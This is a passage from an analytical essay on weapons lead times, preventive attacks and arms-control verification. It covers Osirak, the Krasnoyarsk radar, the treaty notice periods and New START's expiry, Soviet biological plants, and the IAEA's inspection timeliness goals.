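The last column follows Powell more closely. In his model, even after the shift, the declining state has to offer its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, so it keeps whatever both sides save by avoiding war. The column assumes that the rising state would also lose 0.1 by fighting. At short lead times, this change in the expected settlement makes more difference than several extra years of lead time would. A declining state that expects a reasonable settlement later can tolerate a much larger shift than one that expects its rival to drive the hardest possible bargain.

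The table also suggests that a few months' difference in lead time matters little to this kind of bargaining. With a three-month lead time b is about 0.99, and with a twelve-month one it is 0.95, so in both cases nearly all of the future comes after the weapon is ready. The extra nine months may still determine whether anyone can find the programme and stop it.

The simplification assumes that both sides agree on the numbers and that the rising state can transfer anything of value. It assumes that the declining state can attack only once, at the start, and that a war settles the matter for good. It also assumes that the shift in power happens on schedule and that the rising state cannot choose to stop it. Real cases violate all of these assumptions, some in ways that reverse the result.

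### Why intermediate lead times may be the most dangerous

A preventive attack, like any other response, has to take effect before the weapon is usable, so a state needs enough time as well as the will to attack. If detection takes 4 months and preparing the attack takes 3, the attack will come too late to stop a programme that can produce a weapon in less than 7 months.

Together with the bargaining condition, this gives a range of lead times in which a preventive attack is a danger. If the weapon is closer than that, an attack comes too late, and if it is further away, the two sides can find a bargain. Suppose the weapon would cut the declining state's chance of victory by 0.3. Under the harsher assumption about who keeps the gains from peace, the rising state can offer enough to prevent an attack only if the weapon is more than about nine years away, compared with about three and a half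 years under Powell's assumption. With these invented numbers, the danger starts at 7 months and ends somewhere between three and a half and nine years.

The upper limit is the less reliable one. After eight years of work, a ten-year programme has only two years left, and the rising state cannot recover what it has already spent. A rival that can attack at any time may wait until then. A long lead time therefore protects a state that stays far from a weapon, but it may only postpone an attack on a state that is steadily getting closer to having one.

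The lower limit can fail because a rival that knows it would be too slow has reason to prepare. It can keep aircraft and target lists ready, which cuts the preparation time to days, or attack on suspicion before it has found a programme. But a state within weeks of a bomb may already deter attack to some extent, since a failed attack could leave the attacker facing an angry nuclear power.

The chance to attack may also pass before the weapon is ready. A government can move its plants into tunnels, or start up a reactor that would spread radiation if bombed. A rival that wants to attack then has to do so before that happens, even if the weapon is still years away.

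### What the rival can see

Powell's rising state grows stronger whatever it does, as a state with a fast-growing economy might, but a government has to decide to build a bomb. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) shows that if rivals can see this decision perfectly, peace prevails. A long, visible lead time then prevents both the weapon and the war, because the would-be builder knows it would be attacked before it finished and so doesn't start.

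Problems arise when a state might finish a weapon before its rivals notice. Suppose the bomb would be worth 10 to the builder, which would lose 20 if attacked. It gains on average by trying if its rival has less than a one-in-three chance of finding out in time. Suppose also that the rival would lose 30 if the bomb appeared and 10 if it attacked successfully. It then gains on average by attacking once it thinks the chance that a programme exists is more than one in three. Debs and Monteiro conclude that states may strike without conclusive evidence. An innocent state that has suitable plants and restricts access to them could easily look suspicious enough to be attacked. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes it no longer had.

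A shorter lead time makes the builder more likely to finish before anyone reacts. A rival that knows this has more reason to act on weak evidence. This is the strongest objection to treating very short lead times as safe from preventive attack.

Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, add the passage of time. In their model, a programme's advances and its rival's discovery of them both depend partly on chance. Unless the two sides reach a deal, the rival watches and attacks only when the weapon seems imminent. It waits because programmes often stall, so it may never have to fight. But it can wait too long and be surprised by a finished bomb, or misread the signs and start a war over a programme that was far from complete. Bas and Coe prove in an appendix that if the weapon does appear, the rival will offer just enough to keep the peace.

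In this model the risk of attack depends on the rival's estimate of the time remaining, which may be badly wrong. Bas and Coe report that the historical evidence fits their predictions, contrary to earlier studies. If they are right, danger peaks late in a programme, however long the programme is, which suggests that a long lead time is not safe in itself.

### The record of attacks

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had other causes. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied the German programme, and one bombing raid in 1943 set production back by only a few months. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power reactor at Bushehr in the 1980s as part of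 a wider campaign against economic targets. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) noted in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that only two strikes had come in peacetime by then, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

Governments have considered many more attacks than they have carried out. President Kennedy's officials discussed attacking China's programme with tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked for American help against a South African plant. Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's programme in 1994, until a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis.

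In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) analysed these events statistically for the years 1941 to 2000. They included attacks that governments had seriously considered as well as those they carried out, which gave them many more cases to compare. States were more likely to attack, or to consider it, when they had already fought the country building the weapon and when that country was highly autocratic. In an earlier version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) also reported that expected retaliation and international condemnation did not deter attackers in the way previous writers had claimed.

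The case histories fit that last result less well. According to Fuhrmann, the likely military consequences helped to dissuade American officials from bombing China and North Korea, and India worried about condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush was confident that the air force could destroy Syria's reactor but expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning. A statistical test could easily miss this kind of restraint, because if a state looks too dangerous to attack, its rivals may never discuss the idea seriously enough to leave a record.

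The known programmes are also not a random sample, because states that expect an attack may decide not to build, or may hide what they build. Rivals with a history of war have more reason both to seek the bomb and to attack each other, which makes it hard to say how much the programme itself adds. The peacetime evidence consists of two strikes, both on autocracies that had fought Israel more than once, and that is too few to estimate precisely how much either fact mattered. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press implied, because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. The strikes of 2025 and 2026 came after Iran and Israel had begun firing missiles at each other, so they don't clearly contradict the theory.

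The evidence is mixed on the question that matters most for lead time, which is whether the danger to a state rises as it gets closer to a bomb. Sobek, Foster and Robison compared nuclear programmes with the start of militarised conflicts across many countries and found support for their expectation that the risk grows as a state nears a weapon. But the two peacetime strikes, on Iraq and Syria, came early. Fuhrmann notes that neither country was on the verge of building a weapon, and that each programme depended on a single plant.

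The findings are compatible if attackers face two different deadlines. A dispute can turn violent at any time before the bomb is finished, and violence may become more likely as the bomb nears completion. An air raid on a particular plant has to happen while the plant is still a good target. Both peacetime strikes hit reactors that were not yet operating. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Israel argued in 1981 that it had to act before the Iraqi reactor started up because destroying it later could cause a nuclear meltdown.

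Research on latent capability uses a broader group of states, including many that never tried to build a bomb. *Almost Nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) presents a dataset, with 253 entries, of the known enrichment and reprocessing plants built between 1939 and 2012. These plants make fissile material, so the data cover the first part of the lead time and leave out the weaponisation lead time. The dataset also includes laboratory-scale facilities, such as one in Algeria. A study that only records whether a country has such a plant will therefore group states weeks from a bomb's worth of material with states decades away, and it cannot test for a peak at intermediate lead times.

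Studies of latency and conflict have reached inconsistent results, partly because regimes differ. Researchers who separated regimes by type found that latency was associated with more conflict mainly in personalist dictatorships, where neither voters nor a ruling elite can restrain the leader. Latency may also help a state bargain. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a state bargains best when it is close enough to a bomb to threaten to build one, but not so close that nobody would believe its promise to stop. Intermediate lead times may therefore produce both more attacks and more deals, depending on how the bargaining goes.

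### Iraq, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak research reactor from France in 1976, saying it was for scientific purposes. It was under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the site in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran. On 7 June 1981 Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs".

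The strike plausibly delayed an Iraqi bomb. It destroyed the reactor that most observers regarded as the centre of Iraq's nuclear programme. France refused to help the programme afterwards, and Iraq never replaced the reactor. Without a source of plutonium, Iraq had to turn to uranium enrichment, which Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* describes as a harder and slower route.

She nevertheless concludes that the attack increased the long-term danger. Using Iraqi sources that became available after the 2003 invasion, she found that the strike triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* reports her view that the political drive for a weapon had been "inconsistent at best" before the strike. The reactor was also poorly suited to making one. Her 2011 policy brief for International Security,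 *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later acquired a better reactor free from inspection. Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the secret programme. The American-led Duelfer Report, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), likewise found that the loss of the reactor pushed Iraq towards "a more clandestine uranium enrichment program" by the mid-1980s.

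The two accounts are partly about different quantities. Iraq's technical route to a bomb became longer, but Iraq began to pursue it seriously and in secret. A strike leaves the other side with less warning time if the secrecy that follows adds more to the detection delay than the strike added to the lead time, and that may well have happened here. In 1991 American aircraft did not attack some Iraqi nuclear sites because nobody in Washington knew they existed.

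Nobody can know what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone. He was already at war with Iran, which might have given him reason to want a bomb. IAEA inspectors might have caught any diversion of plutonium, and France might then have cut off the fuel. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes it hard to believe that Osirak itself was about to produce several bombs, but it gives less reason to think that Iraq would have stayed as hesitant throughout the 1980s as it was in 1980.

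The case also shows why the assumption that war settles the matter is important. In the earlier example, with a two-year lead time and a shift of 0.3, an air raid that delays the weapon by three years reduces the weight of the period after the weapon from 0.90 to 0.77. The raid is therefore worth about 0.04 to the attacker. That would not justify a war costing 0.1, but it might justify a single raid on an isolated reactor if the attacker expects little retaliation. The raid's value can be negative if it makes a hesitant government determined to build the weapon.

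Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has advanced. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that can already make its own fissile material can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Syria fits this pattern. It bulldozed the remains of its reactor after the 2007 attack and is not known to have built another. Iraq fits less well, since it was also far from a bomb when it was attacked in 1981 but responded by trying much harder to build one.

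## Treaties that restrict the slowest step towards a weapon

A treaty can lengthen a rival's lead time if it restricts the slowest step towards a weapon. An air raid can also do so by destroying part of the rival's programme, but the rival may then continue the rest in secret.

Most weapons systems need several components, and a state in a hurry will work on all of them at once, so its lead time is roughly the time the slowest component takes. A treaty is therefore most useful when it stops work on the component that takes longest to build, provided outsiders can see the construction. A state that breaks out of the treaty then has to begin with a long, visible step.

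Suppose a national missile defence needs radars that take 8 years to build, interceptor missiles that take 3 years and launch sites that take 2 months. (The 3 years is invented. The other two figures are close to American estimates of Soviet work in the 1980s.)

| What a state already has when it breaks out | What it still has to build | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Radars, interceptors and sites | 8 years |
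| Interceptors | Radars and sites | 8 years |
| Radars | Interceptors and sites | 3 years |
| Radars and interceptors | Sites | 2 months |

A treaty that bans the radars preserves the full 8-year lead time, even if one party has a warehouse full of hidden interceptors. If the treaty bans only interceptors, the lead time falls to 3 years once the radars are standing. Banning the radars also makes inspection easier, because a large radar can't be hidden in a warehouse as interceptors can.

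### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 followed this rule. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territories against missiles, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to attack. Each could keep two small defended areas, later reduced to one. A wider defence would need large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many warheads at once. Both countries also wanted such radars to warn of an attack, so the treaty could not simply ban them.

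The negotiators instead required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, where they could see missiles coming but were badly placed to guide interceptors defending the interior. A satellite photograph shows a radar's position and direction, so nobody had to prove what its owner intended. Outside a few permitted uses, neither side could deploy a phased-array radar whose average power in watts, multiplied by its antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million.

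In July 1983 American analysts found a large radar under construction at Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. It was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a declassified American intelligence report, its transmitter was 37 metres high and stood 840 metres from a receiver that would be 86 metres high. The analysts compared the site with similar radars whose construction they had watched from the start, and estimated that work had been under way for two to two and a half years, which puts the start in the first half of 1981. They expected the exterior to be complete by 1986.

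The Soviet government had approved the radar in September 1979, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002). This probably explains why the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) put the start of construction a decade before the Soviet admission. Another article in the paper, *Soviet Radar Site*, gave 1987 as the year the radar would start working. On these dates, the lead time from approval to operation was about eight years, and the United States discovered the radar just under four years after approval.

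The remaining warning time was probably more than four years, because Soviet radars tended to run late. Podvig records that two sister radars the government ordered in 1975 began operating in 1984 and 1985, five years behind schedule. At that pace the Krasnoyarsk radar would have been ready in 1988 or 1989. But although the treaty restricted such radars partly because they are easy to see, a building site nearly a kilometre across had gone unnoticed for at least two years.

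Officials disagreed about what the radar was for. Twenty senators wrote to President Reagan that its inland site gave up at least six minutes of warning of an attack, and that this made sense only if the radar was meant to direct a missile defence. The imagery analysts judged that it was for early warning, because its antennas leaned back 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet warning radars, while the radars that managed Moscow's missile defence leaned back 25. Podvig's account supports the analysts, since the radar would have closed a gap in Soviet coverage to the north-east. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), however, a senior CIA analyst told a Senate hearing that the radar's tracking data could also feed a missile defence system. The treaty's rule about location applied whether the radar was used for early warning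 or missile defence.

The Soviet Union said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It stopped construction in October 1987, and the following July it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Washington that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar, which had never operated. A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that a station "as big as an Egyptian pyramid" had openly violated the treaty.

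The halt in construction had not satisfied the Americans. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar* described how the Soviet Union might stop a few months short of completion and then use the threat of a rapid breakout as a bargaining chip. The lead time to a working radar would remain shortened for as long as the half-built one stood, so Reagan instructed his negotiators that even a complete freeze would not correct the violation and that the Soviet Union had to take the radar down.

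The radars the treaty permitted were a more serious weakness. Frank Carlucci, then the defence secretary, counted eight new large radars besides the one at Krasnoyarsk in *Report to the President on Responses to Soviet ABM Treaty Violations*, a Pentagon study from late 1988. All eight were legal. The intelligence agencies agreed that these radars could technically support a widespread missile defence but disagreed about whether Moscow would rely on them for one. The Soviet Union had also spent about two decades developing a defence system whose first sites it could deploy within about two months of breaking ground. If the legal radars were good enough, the slowest step was already over, and the remaining lead time depended on how many interceptors the Soviet Union had and how fast it could install them.

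### Detecting a violation early enough

Most American officials accepted that no treaty could guarantee the discovery of every violation. The standard they adopted is associated with Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator who described it to the Senate during hearings on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* reproduces his definition, under which verification is effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This is the inequality between detection delay, response time and lead time, limited to violations large enough to matter militarily.

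The CIA's deputy director gave the Senate almost the same test in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, and added that the ability to detect and respond deters violations. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles. In *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a report of his testimony, he argued that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep. The Soviets would also trust it less each year because they could not flight-test the missiles.

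Nitze's standard soon had a practical test. Early in 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type that the INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. American officials had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring the transfers. That was equal to about 4 per cent of the 1,846 declared missiles it had eliminated by May 1991. Verification had failed if inspectors were required to find everything, but it had probably met Nitze's standard, since 72 shorter-range missiles did little to change the balance in Europe.

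Small violations can still add up, or show that a party is testing what it can get away with. When the Senate considered the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition and added a requirement to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

Deciding what is significant also takes political judgement. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, and Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on lessons from arms control for AI, that neither came from a seismologist.

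A 1989 American assessment of START verification distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation is significant, and having countermeasures that work in time. A government can do well at one of these and badly at the others. At Krasnoyarsk, satellites had collected the essential information by July 1983, but judging its significance took much longer. In July 1988, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, by Reagan's national security adviser, Colin Powell, still described a dispute among officials over whether to declare the radar a "material breach", the legal finding that would let the United States suspend part or all of the treaty.

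His staff's paper contains an unusually clear official statement of the slowest-step rule. All the agencies agreed that the ban on such radars was essential to the treaty, because building one "takes years" and so gives warning that a party is moving towards a national defence. Most officials thought the radar was a material breach because the work already done "erodes that warning time". Hafemeister, a physicist who had worked on the Senate's review of START, called the radar a clear violation but not a militarily significant one, since it would have been little help in shooting down American missiles. Both views can be right, because the radar added little to Soviet defences in 1988 but would have shortened the time needed to build better ones.

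The United States was least prepared with countermeasures. In 1961 Iklé had insisted that a government should know before it signs an agreement that it will be able to react to a violation. By mid-1988 Washington had no military response that it wanted to make to the radar. Reagan ordered the Pentagon to prepare some, and Carlucci's staff proposed eight military programmes and three policy measures, including 50 more land-based missiles and a limited missile defence. None met all of the Pentagon's own criteria. A proposed missile defence experiment would have taken two years, and Carlucci saw little chance that Congress would fund any of the programmes. The staff had also considered keeping two old missile submarines in service but dropped this because the boats would run out of reactor fuel in 1989.

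Reagan refused to conclude a treaty on strategic arms until the Krasnoyarsk radar was gone. This penalty required almost no resources and took effect immediately, and Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that dismantling the radar would open the way to such a treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* was therefore too pessimistic about Krasnoyarsk when it claimed that the Soviet Union had kept the gains from its violations since 1961 without suffering any offsetting loss. Reagan's refusal may have worked only because Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted an agreement, and a less interested leadership might have finished the radar. Long warning still helped, because the Soviet Union had time to change its leaders and its policy before the radar could be used.

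### Notice of withdrawal and of military movements

A treaty can also lengthen warning time by requiring states to announce what they are about to do. The ABM Treaty let a party withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, has a similar clause with three months' notice. Both periods are modest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that a four-month notice period would be at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements, so most of them require longer notice than the NPT.

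The notice requirement worked as intended when the United States left the ABM Treaty. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty lapsed on 13 June 2002. Workers broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska two days later, and the first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. Russia therefore had about 31 months between the announcement and the first interceptor, including the six-month notice period.

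The same episode supports the Pentagon's worry about legal radars. The United States could upgrade warning and tracking radars it already had in Alaska, California, Greenland and England, so it did not have to wait for a new generation of large radars. The component that the treaty's drafters had expected to take longest was largely in place. But two years was still plenty of warning, because a few interceptors posed no threat to the Russian arsenal.

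North Korea's departure from the NPT went much worse. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had only one day of notice left to serve. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. But North Korea did not test a bomb until October 2006, so other governments had more than three and a half years to act. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Nuclear Boomerang* describes the American reaction in 2003 as uncharacteristically tolerant and adds that neither sanctions nor later summit diplomacy reversed the programme. A longer notice period would not have produced a stronger response.

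States can also avoid giving notice by suspending a treaty instead of withdrawing from it. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty required three months' notice for withdrawal and had no provision for suspension.

For conventional forces, the aim is usually to distinguish an exercise from preparations for an attack. The Vienna Document, a set of measures agreed by the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, requires 42 days' notice of any exercise involving at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, so a large force that assembles without notice is suspicious in itself. At 13,000 troops, the host must also invite observers. Russia has often used the main loophole, which lets a government wait until an exercise starts to announce it if the troops taking part had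 no warning.

Notice requirements do little against a government willing to ignore them. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian forces massing on its borders, and Russia did not give one. By then American officials had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks. The lack of an explanation strengthened the case that an attack was coming, but Ukraine's allies had no response ready that could prevent it.

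The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited the equipment a surprise attack would need. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep no more than 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of this equipment in the first few years. An attacker would have to bring in equipment from outside the region or manufacture it, which would take time and be hard to hide.

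For much of the Cold War, NATO planners counted on about two weeks' warning of a full-scale attack. In late 1989 American intelligence estimates rose to more than a month, and by the early 1990s Pentagon planners assumed Moscow would need as much as two years to mount an offensive across Europe. The treaty does not account for all of this increase. The Soviet Union began withdrawing troops before the signing, and both the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Moscow had also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals before the limits applied, and many of them could have been brought back by rail. But under the limits, any return to the old numbers would have been a visible breach, at least until Russia stopped observing the treaty in 2007. Russia formally withdrew in 2023.

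### After the limits of New START

New START, which expired on 5 February 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Both countries have many warheads in storage, and many of their missiles carry fewer warheads than they could, so they can add warheads much faster than they can build missiles or submarines.

In 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, which publishes widely used estimates of nuclear arsenals, calculated that the two deployed arsenals could roughly double if each side loaded its existing missiles and bombers fully. How long this would take depends on the weapon:

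| American force | What reloading involves | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Crews load bombs and cruise missiles from storage | Days to weeks |
| Submarines | Crews add warheads to missiles when each boat is in port | Months |
| Land missiles | Crews open silos one at a time and refit the missiles | A year to several years |

Submarines offer the largest increase within a year. The United States usually has about 12 armed submarines with 20 missiles each, so one extra warhead per missile would add 240 warheads. Each of the 400 land-based missiles carries a single warhead, but roughly half of them could carry three, which would add another 400 warheads. Bombers are the quickest to load, but the treaty never restricted their loading much, because it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

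The treaty limited both a fast step, attaching stored warheads to missiles, and a slow one, building silos and submarines. Attaching warheads takes weeks or months, and a satellite cannot see how many are under a missile's nose cone. Building silos and submarines takes years and happens in plain view. For some time after the treaty's expiry, the number of existing missiles and bombers still caps how far either side can expand. No similar physical constraint keeps either side within the old warhead limit, which depended on inspectors counting warheads on selected missiles. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed under the treaty.

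Vladimir Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the main limits for another year if the United States did the same. On the day the treaty ended, Donald Trump rejected an extension and called for a new, modernised agreement. The following week, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Congress had already prepared for the expiry. The US Navy had disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 missile submarines to comply with New START. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start reopening them but barred the Navy from committing the money before March 2026. Reopening all the tubes would make room for 56 more missiles.

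Either country can stay within the old limits while reducing the time it would need to exceed them, for example by reopening tubes or training loading crews. If the other country does the same, the result is the same race to shorten lead times that could follow abolition.

### Weapons without a slow, visible step

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no such slow step to restrict. It prohibits making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it does not restrict the number or size of fermenters, since industry needs them to make vaccines, antibiotics and beer. The convention also has no inspectorate.

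The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of its production capacity was in mobilisation plants, which did other work or stood idle in peacetime but had orders to make weapons in wartime. Pharmaceutical factories at Kurgan and Penza made antibiotics and were to switch to anthrax if war approached. The largest dedicated plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had ten 20,000-litre fermenters. Ken Alibek, who ran it in the 1980s and later defected to the United States, said it could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in some 220 days.

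These plants let the Soviet Union finish the slow step before it needed a weapon. It could build the factories over many years as part of an ordinary industry, and the remaining lead time was the time needed to change what they produced. Detection was also slow. American suspicions grew after an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in 1979, but the scale of the programme became clear to Western governments only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. That was 14 years after the convention took effect in 1975, whereas detecting the radar at Krasnoyarsk took two or two and a half years. Visitors could have learned a good deal at Stepnogorsk, which had bunkers and a chamber for testing explosives, but much less at an antibiotics factory that kept its wartime orders in a safe.

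Inspectors with free access to every fermentation plant might have done better, but governments have reasons to refuse such access. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency for each side to be confident that the other is complying, but that what inspectors learn can also help an attacker. Inspections of sites for rebuilding nuclear weapons carry the same risk. Coe and Vaynman argue that an agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected country, and that often no such level exists.

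The cases include Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. Together they account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein feared that inspectors would help the United States locate him and his security forces. His fear was reasonable, since American intelligence did use the inspections, and American and British aircraft attacked his security forces in 1998. The theory fits these cases well, but a government that intends to cheat will also cite its security when it refuses inspectors, and outsiders may be unable to tell the two motives apart.

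An agreement needs less transparency when the weapon it restricts takes longer to build. If a weapon takes eight years to build and the response takes two, inspectors have six years to detect the work in time, and occasional visits may be enough. If conversion takes two months, the inspected country has to accept something close to a permanent presence of inspectors. A treaty that restricts slow-to-build components can therefore work with less access than one that restricts components that can be built quickly. Nuclear inspectors similarly have to visit more often where material is closer to use in a bomb.

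In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the problem is worse for some technologies. They classify weapons by how easily an observer can distinguish them from their civilian counterparts, and by how far the technology is integrated into the civilian economy and the rest of the armed forces. Weapons that are harder to distinguish require more intrusive inspections, and inspections of more integrated technologies expose more unrelated secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is both difficult to distinguish and highly integrated, because inspectors then need extensive access to the places where it would reveal the most unrelated secrets.

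Daley contrasts missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large, stays where it is and has no civilian use, so satellites can do most of the monitoring. A fermenter may hold beer, a vaccine or a biological agent, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. He adds that these difficulties were only one reason negotiators failed to agree on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments also argued about commercial confidentiality, research on defences against biological attack, and export controls.

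How quickly a state can take a step towards a weapon can matter as much as how easily observers can identify the equipment involved or how closely that equipment is tied to other military systems. An observer can easily distinguish a nuclear bomb from civilian equipment, but crews can load stored bombs onto aircraft within days. The radars covered by the ABM Treaty were ambiguous in purpose and closely tied to Soviet early warning, but the treaty could still regulate them because they took years to build and could not be moved.

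## Nuclear inspections and the Iran agreement's one-year limit

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around lead times, and visits more often where material is closer to being usable in a bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 agreement with Iran used lead time more directly, choosing limits that would keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb.

### How lead times set the inspection schedule

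Safeguards are the agency's accounting, inspections and monitoring. Its glossary of safeguards terms, IAEA (2022), defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is uranium containing at least 20 per cent of that isotope. The figures allow for losses in manufacture.

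Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb. The estimates assume the state already has every plant it needs, has tested its methods and has made all the other parts. They exclude transport and final assembly. Conversion time is therefore close to the shortest lead time a fully prepared state could achieve, and most states would need far longer.

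Planners use a third quantity, detection time, to decide how often to inspect. The current glossary defines it as the estimated time available to detect a step towards a bomb. The previous edition defined it as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion (the removal of material from peaceful use) and its discovery, which was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. The agency also set a target detection time, called a timeliness goal, for each class of material. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, quotes the goals for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activity.

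| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

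The significant quantity and the time determine the workload, because inspectors want to visit often enough that nobody can remove a significant quantity between visits. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, Moore (2025) calculates that halving the figure for plutonium would require about twice as many inspections. Because the agency is chronically short of money, its members treat the figure, a technical constant, as a political question.

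Suppose inspectors visit a store of used reactor fuel once a month and have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a diversion at each visit, independent of the other visits. Someone who removes fuel just after one visit faces three more in the next three months. The chance of going undetected at all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so the chance of detection within three months is 87.5 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent would require a 63 per cent chance of detection at each visit.

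Detection may still come too late. If the conversion time is three months and other governments need two months to respond, only the first visit comes early enough, and the chance of detecting the violation in time is 50 per cent. It is also generous to assume that the visits' chances of success are independent. If the violator has found a way to deceive the inspectors' instruments, the second and third visits will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

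### When the violator chooses the date

A careful violator would start just after an inspector's visit. Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, two researchers in Germany, used game theory to study how quickly safeguards detect a violation. In their model, the inspector chooses when to visit, the violator chooses when to start, and the violator gains from every day that passes before detection.

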